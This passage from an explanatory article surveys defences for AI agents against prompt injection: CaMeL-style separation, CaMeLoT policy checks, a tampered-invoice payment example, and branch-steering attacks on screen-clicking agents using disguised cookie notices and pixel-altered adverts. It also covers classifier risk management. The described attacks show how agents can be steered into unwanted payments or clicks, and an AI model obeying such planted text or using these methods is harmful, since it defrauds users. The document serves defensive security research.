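With the policies off, one program let an attacker choose the agent's tool calls by writing instructions in a file. The user had asked the agent to follow the file's instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool.

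To close the gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every operation passes on its tags, and proved its security properties in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. Their agent develops its program on artificial data and touches real data only once the program works. The program may "endorse" an untrusted value, declaring it acceptable for a particular use. The model has to write the endorsement before it sees any outside data, so text planted in that data can't induce one. The agent completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

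CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. CaMeL evaluates each call when it happens, so it may do an hour of work before a policy blocks the final step, and its policies can't easily express a rule such as "close every ticket that you open". CaMeLoT translates the program into a map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. If there is one, the planning model receives a description of it and tries again. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies for tool calls. The other six depend at least partly on facts that aren't known until the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

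*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems, where an injection in one agent's database can otherwise spread to the next.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the plumber's invoice in their inbox. The invoice is for $940, and an attacker has tampered with the file. In an ordinary agent, the attacker could use a hidden line to request a second payment to their own account, and the software would carry it out like any other request.

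A CaMeL-style agent writes its program before any model reads the invoice. The program finds the file, uses the quarantined model to extract the account number and the total, and makes one payment. The hidden line can't add a second payment because the program has only one.

The attacker can still change what the quarantined model reads. A hidden sentence could make it return $9,400 as the total, or a different account number. If the invoice is a scan, the attacker could try the same with faint pixel changes. This is the targeted attack on an image classifier, *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*, where *x* is the scan, δ is the pixel changes, and *t* is the wrong total. Separation has turned the prompt injection into an ordinary evasion attack, so the attacker can corrupt an answer but can't choose the system's action.

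A policy can stop this too. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids the agent from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. But both come from the invoice, so the rule would also block payment of an honest invoice.

A more practical policy would take the account number from the user's own list of suppliers and cap the amount. With a $1,000 cap, the attacker can cause an overpayment of at most $60, and the money goes to the real plumber. An outsider then has little to gain, though a dishonest plumber might still try the attack.

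If the invoice visibly shows $9,400, the model has read it correctly and the problem is ordinary fraud. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent worked this way. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The researchers consider this a limit of the whole approach, because knowing where a value came from isn't enough to know whether it is true.

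### Agents that click on a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. A policy that can check a request to send money can't check a request to click at a certain position, because the click's effect depends on what is displayed there. The planning model also has to write its program without seeing the screen.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for many possible screens. The program queries a quarantined vision model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against an expected condition, and follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

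The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. The rate was 28% on the first attempt.

An attacker can't add a branch to the agent's program but can steer the agent into an existing one, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many programs include a step that closes cookie notices, because many websites show them. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In another attack, they used gradients to alter an advertisement's pixels so that the vision model returned the position the attacker chose instead of the one the program requested.

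They then added a different model to check the vision model's answers. The altered advertisement got past it even when the check was strict enough to often raise false alarms. An agent of this kind therefore needs a vision model that resists adversarial examples, although separation still prevents actions that the program doesn't contain.

### Policies and what developers have adopted

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this, and admits that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for cloud permissions. Tallam and Miller expect that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

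A model can write the rules instead, as in Progent. Progent's model reads only the trusted request, so a planted email can't widen the permissions, but the model may still write a rule that allows too much. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, Progent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks against it succeeded. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes another system, DRIFT, which learns its rules while the agent runs.

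Google and Microsoft have published the code for CaMeL and a similar system called Fides, respectively. Both are research software, and the measures developers describe for their own products are mostly simpler, such as Meta's rule about combinations of abilities. The automatic check in Claude Code spares users repeated clicking, but it again relies on recognising a dangerous action, and Rehberger's attack got past it.

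### Managing risk around a classifier

A company can also limit the damage from a fooled classifier without making the classifier robust. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should do this, because a robust model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and attacks are rare.

They compare the costs in a simple model. Let *A* be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the classifier robust. Every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust classifier is worth having only when

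*z* < *pA*

If the standard classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust classifier must be at least 94.05% accurate, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

*z* < *pAr* / (1 − *p* + *pr*)

For *r* = 10, the acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues explain that *r* can be large because a bank that wrongly approves a loan may recover the money from an ordinary borrower, but a fraudster will have moved it out of reach.

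Real robust classifiers do worse under attack than the formula assumes. The large image network from October 2020 mislabelled about a third of attacked photographs. If 1% of inputs were attacks, using it would be worthwhile once a successful attack did about six times as much harm as an ordinary error, not counting the extra training it needs.

Other measures work by making attacks harder or by catching their results:

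- **Rate limits** hinder attackers who learn from the classifier's answers. At 1,000 queries a day, the median attack by Ilyas and colleagues would take more than seven years if the classifier returned only its top label, but 12 days if it returned every score, so hiding the scores matters as much as the limit. Neither helps much against an attacker with good surrogate models, who may need only a few queries.
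- **Human review** catches altered inputs that a person can recognise. Reviewers who see only uncertain cases will miss a well-optimised attack, but adding a random sample of confident answers would cover part of this gap.
- **A second sensor** helps if the attack doesn't affect it. Stripes that confuse a stereo camera shouldn't change the distance that a radar measures. Vassilev and colleagues warn, however, that training one model on several kinds of input doesn't by itself make it robust, and that an attack on one kind can still mislead the whole model.

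### Systems that must act fast or alone

Most of these measures need time or a human reviewer. A bank can hold a suspicious loan application for a day. A car travelling at 30 metres per second can't wait for a reviewer, and a collision can't be undone, so an attack can do great harm and a robust model is very valuable. The car can compare its sensors within milliseconds, but it still has to choose an action when they disagree. If it always brakes, an attacker needs to fool only one sensor to make it stop in traffic.

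Gmail also has to judge attachments quickly and without human help. Scrambling the file-type classifier's input with a secret key meets both conditions. Raff and colleagues would probably approve of this defense because it avoids the loss of accuracy that adversarial training caused.

Agents usually act alone but seldom need to act fast. A payment can wait until the evening, when the user approves all of the day's payments together, and an outgoing email can stay in the outbox for ten minutes.

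An agent that defends a computer network has less time to wait for human approval. Nikolaou and colleagues simulated one that needed approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. In one test, the user said that time was short and told the agent to skip the approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. The delay gives a real intruder more time, but it also keeps the agent from disconnecting a healthy computer when an attacker has faked the signs of an intrusion.
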